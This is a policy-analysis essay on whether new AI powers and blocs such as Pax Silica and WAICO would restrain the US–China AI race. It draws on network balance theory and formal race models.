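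The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is more formal on paper. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create it as an intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation and global governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". It lists general principles but no specific duties. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* adds that WAICO is meant to coordinate development strategies and technical standards and help developing countries build their own AI capabilities.

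AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian founders, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia and several Latin American states. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* matches those totals.

A government could in principle belong to both groupings, buying chips through one and writing standards through the other, but Kazakhstan is the only country on both lists. If governments had joined each body at random, about four of the 193 members of the United Nations would belong to both. An overlap of one or none would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, and wealth could explain part of the shortfall, since most of WAICO's founders are developing countries. The lists alone are therefore only modest evidence of a division into camps.

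| | Pax Silica | WAICO founder | San Francisco Declaration | Other ties that bear on the divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Joined June 2026 | No | No | ASML sells older chip-making machines to China |
| United Kingdom | Founder | No | Signed | Research has moved towards the US |
| India | Joined February 2026 | No | Signed | Research has moved towards China |
| UAE | Joined January 2026 | No | Signed | Its main AI company sold its Chinese holdings |
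| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | Nvidia chips and a Chinese open model |
| Singapore | Founder | No, but invited | Signed | Large trade with China |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | No | Nickel and copper for AI hardware |
| Kazakhstan | Joined June 2026 | Yes | No | Nvidia deal and Chinese investment |

### Kazakhstan and the State Department's condition

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign the WAICO agreement. According to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Pax Silica attracts countries with technology partnerships and manufacturing jobs, while WAICO offers them a voice in setting standards.

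Kazakhstan also has business with both sides. It has minerals needed for AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres. In 2026 its government signed an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion. Chinese direct investment in the country had reached a record $2.8 billion the year before. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, has announced plans for a joint economic security zone there to protect mineral supplies. President Tokayev attended the opening of the Shanghai conference at which WAICO began, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan becomes founding member of World AI Cooperation Organization*.

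The State Department has since said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision for AI. The Straits Times cites an August Reuters report that Washington was preparing to tell a dozen countries they would be excluded from Pax Silica if they joined the Chinese framework. This condition is new and does not appear in the declaration Kazakhstan signed. In June, Helberg was still calling Pax Silica "very flexible", according to Sentinel Assam's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*.

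Suppose there are only two issues, supply chains and AI standards, and the United States and China oppose each other on both. Each agreement scores +1 and each disagreement −1, as in the earlier four-state example. Suppose also that a state that leaves one grouping sides with the other on both issues.

| Kazakhstan's choice | Kazakhstan–US | Kazakhstan–China | US–China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in both | 0 | 0 | −2 |
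| Leaves WAICO | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Leaves Pax Silica | −2 | +2 | −2 |

While Kazakhstan stays in both, it has a cross-cutting tie with each leader, because it agrees with each on one issue and disagrees on the other. The State Department's condition links the two issues, so a choice about standards is also a choice about chips and minerals. Whichever side Kazakhstan then chooses, its ties all fall on that side of the divide and become reinforcing. Structural balance theory predicts this pressure on a state whose two friends are enemies, but here the United States is applying it deliberately.

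The last column of the table is a bigger problem for the 1964 argument. Kazakhstan's double membership leaves the score between the United States and China at −2, because it doesn't make the two countries partners on anything. Kazakhstan could be a useful intermediary, but only if both countries' leaders value its help.

The condition can also lose Washington some partners. Suppose a government values Pax Silica at 5 and WAICO at 3. It will stay in both if it thinks the chance of being excluded from Pax Silica is below 60 per cent, and leave WAICO if it thinks the chance is higher. A government that values Pax Silica at 3 and WAICO at 5 would never leave WAICO, so enforcing the condition would push it fully into the Chinese grouping. Washington has a serious reason for the condition, because a partner with American chips and close Chinese ties could become a route around export controls.

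Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco Declaration may be an early sign of exclusion, but it is weak evidence because more than half of the Pax Silica signatories, including Germany, are also absent.

The UAE faced similar pressure earlier. American officials worried about the links between G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and Chinese firms such as Huawei. By early 2024 G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and that April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The UAE gave up a cross-cutting tie for better access to American technology.

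Beijing does not seem to have publicly set a matching condition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that China has to court other countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a strong network of allies. The Straits Times mentions a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials offered South-East Asian governments "exclusive privileges" for backing their framework. A government can accept such privileges and still keep its American ties, so for now most of the pressure to choose sides comes from Washington.

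### Humain's Chinese model and American chips

Saudi Arabia has joined neither grouping, but Humain, its state-backed AI company, works with both American and Chinese technology. In September 2026, Humain unveiled a platform that runs on a Chinese company's open model, according to an Associated Press story in Business Standard. The kingdom also has a deal with Nvidia to expand its AI computing.

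The State Department's condition gives Washington no hold over Humain, because Saudi Arabia has no membership to lose. The new American rule on remote access to chips concerns a data centre's customers, and Humain can run a Chinese model without serving a Chinese customer. The Saudi arrangement may therefore last longer than Kazakhstan's.

But the two ties are very unequal. Beijing gains little leverage from a model that Humain has already downloaded and could replace with another open one, though switching would take time and sacrifice some quality. Humain would find Nvidia's chips much harder to replace. If Washington insisted that Saudi Arabia choose, Humain would probably drop the model and keep the chips.

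The loss would be small for Beijing too. A developer earns little directly from a model it gives away, although it would lose a prominent user and some influence over the tools that Gulf programmers learn. So the Saudi case shows that technology can cross the divide fairly easily, but it gives neither leader much reason for restraint.

Open models cross the divide elsewhere too. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told the Associated Press that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications", despite its close alignment with the United States. American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Knowledge also flows from the United States to China, but Washington objects to this. American officials accuse Chinese developers of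 large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Beijing rejects the accusation.

### Trade and investment

Singapore shows how quickly a government may have to move between the two sides. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day Washington announced its rule on AI chips and servers, which limits access for Singapore as well as China, according to ABC Color's *Singapur busca reforzar cooperación en IA con China* (2026). Singapore was not exempt even though it was a founding member of Pax Silica. Its government promised to secure its supply of chips, and three days later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong discussed AI cooperation with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

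Wong wants companies to be free to use both American and Chinese technology, except in the most sensitive fields. In The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, he gives the example of driverless cars. Two Chinese companies are already running commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo is due to start a service there in 2028. Singapore has also compared its AI governance rules with those of both countries so that companies don't have to prove the same thing twice. This technical tie is modest, but it could help keep the two countries' rules compatible.

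Singapore's goods trade with China was S$162.9 billion in 2025, or 11.7 per cent of its total, according to The Business Times' *Singapore, China launch FTA upgrade talks as leaders discuss closer AI ties*. That trade is about 2 per cent of China's total. A break would therefore hurt Singapore far more than China, which gives Singapore a much stronger reason to be careful.

Development finance follows the membership lists more closely. AidData, an American research group, counts 77 low- and middle-income countries where China has given grants or loans for projects that involve AI, according to Business Standard. Four of the seven countries named among the top recipients (Zambia, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya) helped to found WAICO, so Chinese funding and WAICO membership overlap and reinforce each other.

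Pax Silica creates some cross-cutting ties, but they don't give the United States and China a reason for restraint toward each other. Helberg told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar, which are deeply hostile to each other, had never before signed the same document within a single framework. If their companies come to depend on the same supply chains, both governments could have a reason for restraint in the Middle East.

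### Who writes AI papers with whom

The best systematic evidence of ties across the divide comes from AI research. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) collected from a public database nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year, they built one network of countries whose researchers write papers together and another of countries whose researchers cite each other.

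Raw counts mislead because some countries publish far more than others. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But those 52 were about 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were about 5 per cent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each link with a random model that keeps each country's expected number of partners and total volume the same. The result is a score:

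*z* = (observed − expected)/standard deviation.

If the model predicts 100 joint papers with a standard deviation of 10, and two countries write 90, *z* is −1. A tie counted as significant if its average score for 2017–2021 was above 2. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. The US–China scores for both collaboration and citation had been falling since 2000.

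The researchers then grouped countries whose scores had changed in similar ways over time. Among the thirty most productive countries, they reported these patterns:

| Direction of change | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the US, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Towards China, away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Towards both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |

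Australia and Spain moved towards China in all the analyses, but in only one of them did they also move towards the United States.

These research ties don't match the membership lists. Of the nine countries that joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration, six had been moving closer to China in AI research: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Only Britain had clearly moved away. On this evidence, several US partners had a cross-cutting tie with China, at least until 2021.

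The data end before the American chip controls of October 2022 and before commercial chatbots made AI a central issue between governments, so they can't show how either development affected cooperation. Leading companies also publish less of their most valuable work than universities do, which makes the papers a poor guide to cooperation at the frontier.

A falling score does not necessarily mean less cooperation, either. If the expected number of joint papers later rises to 300, with a standard deviation of 30, and the two countries write 210, their score drops from −1 to −3 even though their joint papers have more than doubled. The actual number of papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers did grow. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 counted more of these papers from 2010 to 2021 than for any other pair of countries. For the restraint argument, the amount of joint work that would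 stop matters more than whether it exceeds a random benchmark. The scores show that the two countries were collaborating less relative to the size of their research systems, but they still had a good deal of joint work to lose.

Gallo and colleagues argue that countries linked to both sides soften the polarisation and keep knowledge moving between them. Their study measures these links but does not test whether they have that effect. Pomeroy and colleagues found that bridging states had more conflicts of their own, which is a reason not to assume that they do.

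### What Washington and Beijing would miss

A tie restrains a leader only if losing it would hurt that leader and a replacement would be hard to find. The ratings below are rough judgements about the main ties in AI:

| Tie | Loss to the United States | Loss to China |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia or Singapore | Small | Small |
| Joint research | Moderate, felt slowly | Moderate, felt slowly |
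| American-designed chips | Sales | Large, until Chinese chips can replace them |
| Chinese rare earths | Large, until other suppliers can replace them | Sales and bargaining power |
| Chip production in Taiwan | Very large | Large |

Small ties add up only if a government stands to lose them together. Washington would not normally lose the cooperation of Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Singapore all at once over a quarrel with China. The middle powers could change this by agreeing to act jointly, but the State Department's condition makes them compete for American trust instead.

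The chip trade is the clearest example of a tie that was costly to break but failed to restrain a leader. China, including Hong Kong, provided about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. American governments tightened export controls anyway, because they cared more about slowing Chinese AI than about the company's sales. Nvidia lobbied for access to the Chinese market but did not stop the controls.

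Rare earths, which are used in the powerful magnets found in cars, disk drives and chip-making equipment, had more effect. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after steep American tariff increases, it began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May for lack of magnets. In October China announced much wider controls, including case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses, and President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. The two governments agreed to a truce at the end of that month. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

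Each side could hurt the other, and both pulled back, which is how a costly tie should work under premise 2. But the truce covered tariffs and export controls, and neither government agreed to develop AI more slowly or more carefully. The dispute also began because each side used the other's dependence as a weapon.

Both governments are now trying to escape that position. The Pax Silica signatories declare that economic security requires reducing "excessive dependencies", and China is building up its own chip industry. Suppose a harsh new measure against China would bring Washington a benefit of 5, but losing Chinese rare earths as a result would do it harm of 8. Washington would hold back. If mines and refineries in partner countries cut the harm to 4, it would go ahead. Kazakhstan's minerals could therefore weaken a restraint on the United States, even though its double membership also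 makes it a possible go-between.

Diplomatic contact is easier to keep up. On 19 November 2026, Xi hosted Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *PM Wong, Xi reaffirm close Singapore-China ties amid growing global tensions* reports that Wong welcomed the meeting as a contribution to peace and stability. Such talks can clear up a misunderstanding before it grows. But a leader loses little by cancelling the next meeting, so talks do little to restrain either side unless they produce an agreement that both value.

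Of the things the United States and China both depend on, Taiwan's chip industry would be the most damaging to lose. American companies have almost all their leading AI chips made there, and Chinese factories need large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips. A war over the island would probably stop production for both, which gives each country a strong reason to avoid war but no reason to slow its AI development in peacetime. The restraint is uneven, because export controls already keep most of Taiwan's best AI chips from China. As China makes more of its own AI chips, a larger share of the AI losses from a war would fall on the United States.

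## Whether more AI powers would slow the US–China race

As Taiwan's chip industry shows, a reason to avoid war need not be a reason to slow AI development. Deutsch and Singer did not separate the two, and for the weapons of 1964 they hardly needed to, since governments bought missiles mainly because they feared other countries. But competitors can rush to develop AI without fearing attack. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pose no military threat to one another, yet each hurries to release better models than the others. The United States and China could likewise settle their disputes over Taiwan and trade and still both want to be first in AI.

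How much countries want a lead in AI depends on what it would bring them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the prospect of a decisive advantage could drive even responsible governments to cut corners. A country that races may lose, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the winning AI. Deutsch and Singer's 1964 argument is about war, but humans could lose control of AI without any state attacking another, so fewer wars would not make a careless race safe.

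Countries can rush AI development even when no decisive advantage is at stake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures.

### More teams and less enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In it, *n* teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

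A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε then faces a gain and a cost:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
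- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. Going from two powers to four doubles *n*, so enmity has to halve just to keep the risk where it was.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every pair of teams the same enmity, whereas Deutsch and Singer expected a mixture of friends and opponents. The formula still works if *e* is a team's average enmity and every team has the same mixture. The table uses μ = 1. In its last column, each power has one complete enemy and does not mind if any of the others wins.

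| Powers | All complete enemies | All at half enmity | One enemy each, the rest friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% | 17% |

The last column supports the 1964 argument, but the result depends on friends being very close. Adding friends lowers the risk only if each power's enmity towards its friends is less than 1/*n* of its enmity towards its enemy, where *n* is the number of powers. With four powers, Washington would have to mind an Indian victory less than a quarter as much as a Chinese one. The order of June 2026 that cut off both British and Chinese users from Anthropic's newest models suggests that Washington is warier of its friends than that.

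The formula also treats every newcomer as the leaders' equal, but no candidate is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the top two teams matter when all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader's safety is then Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is enmity. A third power far behind would not change Δ, but it might reduce *e* by mediating. Reducing *e* from 1 to 0.6 would raise the safety of a leader with a lead of 0.3 from 0.3 to 0.5. A weak mediator could therefore make the race safer, even though a strong new competitor would make it more dangerous.

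Extra teams can also make a race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the most risks and the winner of a large field is less likely to be weak. But this happens only when capability matters so much that the risk was already low. At half enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent when μ, the importance of capability, is 6. When μ is 1, it raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent.

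### Racing without enmity

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, leaves enmity out altogether. The labs in Gan's model compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves their odds of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each lab therefore keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. It will accept another month of delay only if that month removes at least this much danger:

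*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The figure is 5.0 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four.

Gan applies this to a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

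| | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

The levels are only illustrative, because Gan fitted the model to figures for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the effect is more informative, and it goes against the idea that extra competitors calm a race. Gan's main version assumes that the number of labs does not change the industry's total danger at any given pace. If each new lab instead adds danger of its own, individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

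In this model, each new lab brings its own computing power. But chip production is limited, so a new AI power might instead take chips that would have gone to the leaders. Gan cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed, so this may not slow the race either.

Being behind also seems to encourage haste. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two firms in which the firm behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. A third firm that caught up quickly could presumably end the pause early. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect in its title as the main result of a two-player experiment with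 people. Only one competitor can lead, so each newcomer adds to the number behind.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Better safety can also increase risk in that model, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

Research on networks is more favourable to Deutsch and Singer. In the basic game of *To regulate or not* (2019), safety precautions lower a team's payoff each round and slow it down, so only the chance of a disaster discourages teams from skipping them. For example, if two teams share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, precautions lower a team's payoff by 1, and an unsafe team is one and a half times as fast as a safe one, then the unsafe team gets 2.4 a round and its safe rival gets 0.6. Two safe teams would get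 1 each.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places this game on networks, where teams deal only with their neighbours. When a few teams have far more connections than the rest, the conflict between safety and speed becomes milder, and influencing those few can move the others towards safety. So the pattern of ties matters as well as the number of teams, as in the argument about cross-cutting ties. But in AI the best-connected participants are the United States and China. Also, a disaster in the basic game hurts only the team that took the risk, whereas losing human control of a powerful AI would hurt others too.

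### When two states would pause

Racing may not be in a state's interest at all if it fears the technology enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. A win by a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state has none. Racing improves the odds of winning, and four things determine whether it is worth it:

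- the capability gap between the states;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence;
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the value of a safe win.

If *C* is 2, losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

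| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pauses if its rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pauses even if its rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When *C* is below both thresholds, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". When it is above both, each state pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). When it is between them, each would pause if it believed the other would ("Trust"). When one state is ahead, there can also be "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Under the conditions in the table's top row, but with a capability gap of 0.2, this happens if *C* is 3. The laggard would pause only if *C* were above about 3.6.

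New AI powers could slow the race by reducing the winner's advantage. If the country that came second could still buy comparable systems elsewhere, or had partners who would not submit to the winner, it would have less to fear from losing. But a new power that joins the race will probably start as a laggard, and laggards are the most tempted to race. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium, though they infer this from the 2013 model and have not worked it out.

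They are optimistic because they think open letters, opinion polls and safety summits show growing fear of losing control. That is weaker evidence than the mathematics, because voters and researchers do not make the choice. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Whether the leaders look elsewhere

If new AI powers divided the leaders' attention, Washington and Beijing should be focusing less on each other. American statements suggest otherwise. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading "China, and all others". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, the US government calls for exporting American AI to friendly countries so that they don't turn to America's rivals, and for countering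 Chinese influence in international bodies. The State Department's condition for membership of Pax Silica has a similar purpose. The government's interest in other countries therefore comes largely from its concern with China, and officials working on Emirati data centres, for example, may still be thinking mostly about Beijing.

Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the idea of a US–China race and calls it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. Public documents reveal little about secret programmes, however. If China is holding back, competition from India or Europe is probably not the reason, since neither is close to the frontier. Rendall and colleagues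 also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, because it has allowed some exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

Even a real distraction might not reduce haste. Waltz feared that governments would misjudge rivals they watched less closely, but in the 2013 model knowing less about a rival can make teams safer. For two complete enemies with μ at 2, the risk is 42 per cent if each knows the other's capability and 33 per cent if each knows only its own. With half the enmity and μ at 1, the same loss of information raises the risk from 42 to 56 per cent. So dividing the leaders' attention would help most if they remained bitter enemies, but according to the other half of the 1964 argument they would become less hostile.

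### Developers, suppliers and customers

The EU, Britain, India and the Gulf states could affect the race in four ways, and each could work in either direction.

| Role | Most likely candidates | How it could slow the race | How it could speed the race up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | The EU with partners | Makes coming second less costly | Adds a competitor near the front |
| Supplier of a bottleneck | The EU (chip-making machines), the Gulf states (energy and capital) | Withholds supplies from both leaders | Expands supplies, or drives one leader to replace them |
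| Contested customer | India and the Gulf states | Stays free to switch suppliers | Rewards whoever arrives first |
| Rule-maker | The EU, with Britain as a tester | Applies the same limits to every developer | Burdens only the developers that comply |

A new frontier developer is the most obvious kind of AI power and, in most of the models, the kind that would increase haste the most. Leicht favours a joint effort by middle powers to build frontier models, but he told Reed in a June 2026 interview that it probably would not happen. Leicht and Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that the competition middle powers can win is adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. That would make them better customers without adding a competitor at the frontier.

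Rendall and colleagues raise another objection to having many developers, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone. If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead with something the others consider too dangerous, the chance that at least one will is 19 per cent with two developers and 41 per cent with five.

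Suppliers have the most direct means of slowing both leaders. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China by withholding export licences, but that restricts only China. In the moratorium model, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. To slow the United States as well, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from supplying the factories in Taiwan that make American chips, and the machines already there would keep running for a while. Customers who are cut off also look for other suppliers. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, it prompted South Korea to develop its own suppliers (Bennett School, 2026). The Gulf states speed up the race, because their energy and money let American companies build more.

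Customers can affect the race by changing the size of the prize and the advantage of arriving first. In Gan's formula for two labs, doubling the prize raises the amount of danger a month's delay must remove to be worthwhile, from 5.0 to 6.1 per cent. A large Indian market that goes to a single winner would have this effect. But Gan notes that arriving first matters less if customers can switch to a later model. With three labs, halving the advantage of arriving early lengthens the takeoff from 18 to about 29 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Brookings wants middle powers to keep a choice of suppliers, which by this reasoning might slow the race, as long as governments avoid long exclusive contracts. But much of the prize for Washington and Beijing is military, and Indian or Saudi purchasing cannot change that part.

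### Rules from outside the frontier

A country that does not build frontier models can still regulate the companies that want to sell there. This is attractive because, in Gan's results, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. But the rule has to limit speed. Requiring three racing labs to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the labs respond by racing harder.

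In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that middle powers can set such a rule. His main example is the EU's AI Act of 2024. He thinks its code of practice for the most capable models is well designed, but expects that a company facing a burdensome requirement would get the US government to press for its removal. He argues that regulation from abroad works best when officials can agree on details without much political attention, but that AI now has the full attention of presidents and voters. He is even more sceptical of a proposal by Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. By his account, the proposal would have middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure.

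Leicht also thinks these efforts do harm, because they use up a country's influence in Washington on a global cause and let American opponents portray AI safety as foreign interference. He would rather see middle powers prepare for misuse of AI and protect their own economies. He accepts that they might one day influence frontier development after all, if this made them strong enough.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the legal texts of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It covers provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding law, and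 no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions dealt with uses of AI nearly four times as often as with capabilities, so most of them apply only once someone has misused a system.

These findings support Leicht's view of present influence, since middle powers other than the EU have hardly tried to bind the companies in the race by law. But they don't show that such laws would fail. Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about whether EU rules spread abroad. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. Others argue that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so changing them for each market would be expensive and the European version becomes the standard.

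Even then, the rules would apply only to companies that want European customers. A military laboratory, or a company that kept its best model for internal use, could keep racing. If American companies complied while Chinese ones stayed out of the European market, the US government might also conclude that the country was handicapping itself.

### Quarrels among lesser powers

New AI powers might also make war between the leaders more likely, through their own conflicts. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) break this risk down into how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers then join opposing sides, how often that escalates and how often attempts to calm it fail.

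Suppose great powers take opposing sides in 20 per cent of smaller conflicts, 10 per cent of those begin to escalate, and diplomacy stops 80 per cent of the escalations. The chance of a great-power war is then 0.4 per cent per conflict. If AI speeds up decisions so much that diplomacy stops only 60 per cent, the chance doubles. These numbers are invented, and Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the total risk, but they think AI may shorten the time for decisions and make information less reliable in a crisis. They list India and Pakistan among the high-risk cases because they believe the two have opposing great-power patrons for the first time.

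Smaller wars can also increase haste, since armies test AI weapons in them and others rush to copy what works. Leicht adds that uneven access to AI could revive dormant conflicts, if a state attacks while it has a temporary advantage or because it expects to fall behind. He says such wars could upset a "shaky US-China peace", among other things. Deutsch and Singer counted each new actor as a source of cross-cutting ties, but a newcomer with an unresolved border dispute may instead draw the US and China into that dispute.

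### Restraint between two powers

If the United States and China can restrain themselves directly, the number of other AI powers may not matter much. The nuclear record gives this view some support. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. According to a study that Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. Their shared interest in preventing new nuclear powers is a difficulty for the view that new powers produce restraint.

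The US and China have so far reached only modest direct agreement on AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, shortly before Trump signed an order asking developers to let US agencies test new models for 30 days before release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that these tests are voluntary.

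On 25 September, after another summit, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November, and Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month.

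An incident channel and a series of talks do not limit how fast either country develops AI. They could still matter in the "Trust" world, where each country would pause if it expected the other to. In the moratorium model, with equal states, a winner who takes everything and uncertainty of 0.1, a government should pause if it puts its rival's chance of pausing above about 48 per cent when *C* is 3, or about 79 per cent when *C* is 2. Talks could raise that confidence, especially if they led to ways of checking what the other side was doing. They would not help in the "Preemption" world, where each government would race even if it was certain that the other had stopped.

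Middle powers could help with verification. Schwab and colleagues think these states cannot write binding treaties for frontier developers on their own but could build the systems that make treaties work. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. A country would not need to be a great power to do this testing if Washington and Beijing both trusted it, though Beijing might not accept a tester from a close American ally.

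Each additional state that could win the race would make an agreement harder to trust. A government that is 80 per cent sure that each of two rivals will comply is only 64 per cent sure that both will, if the rivals decide independently. The United States and China have about 82 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022, so an agreement between them would cover most of the world's capacity. It would cover a smaller share if the EU, India or the Gulf states became the independent AI powers that the 1964 argument requires.
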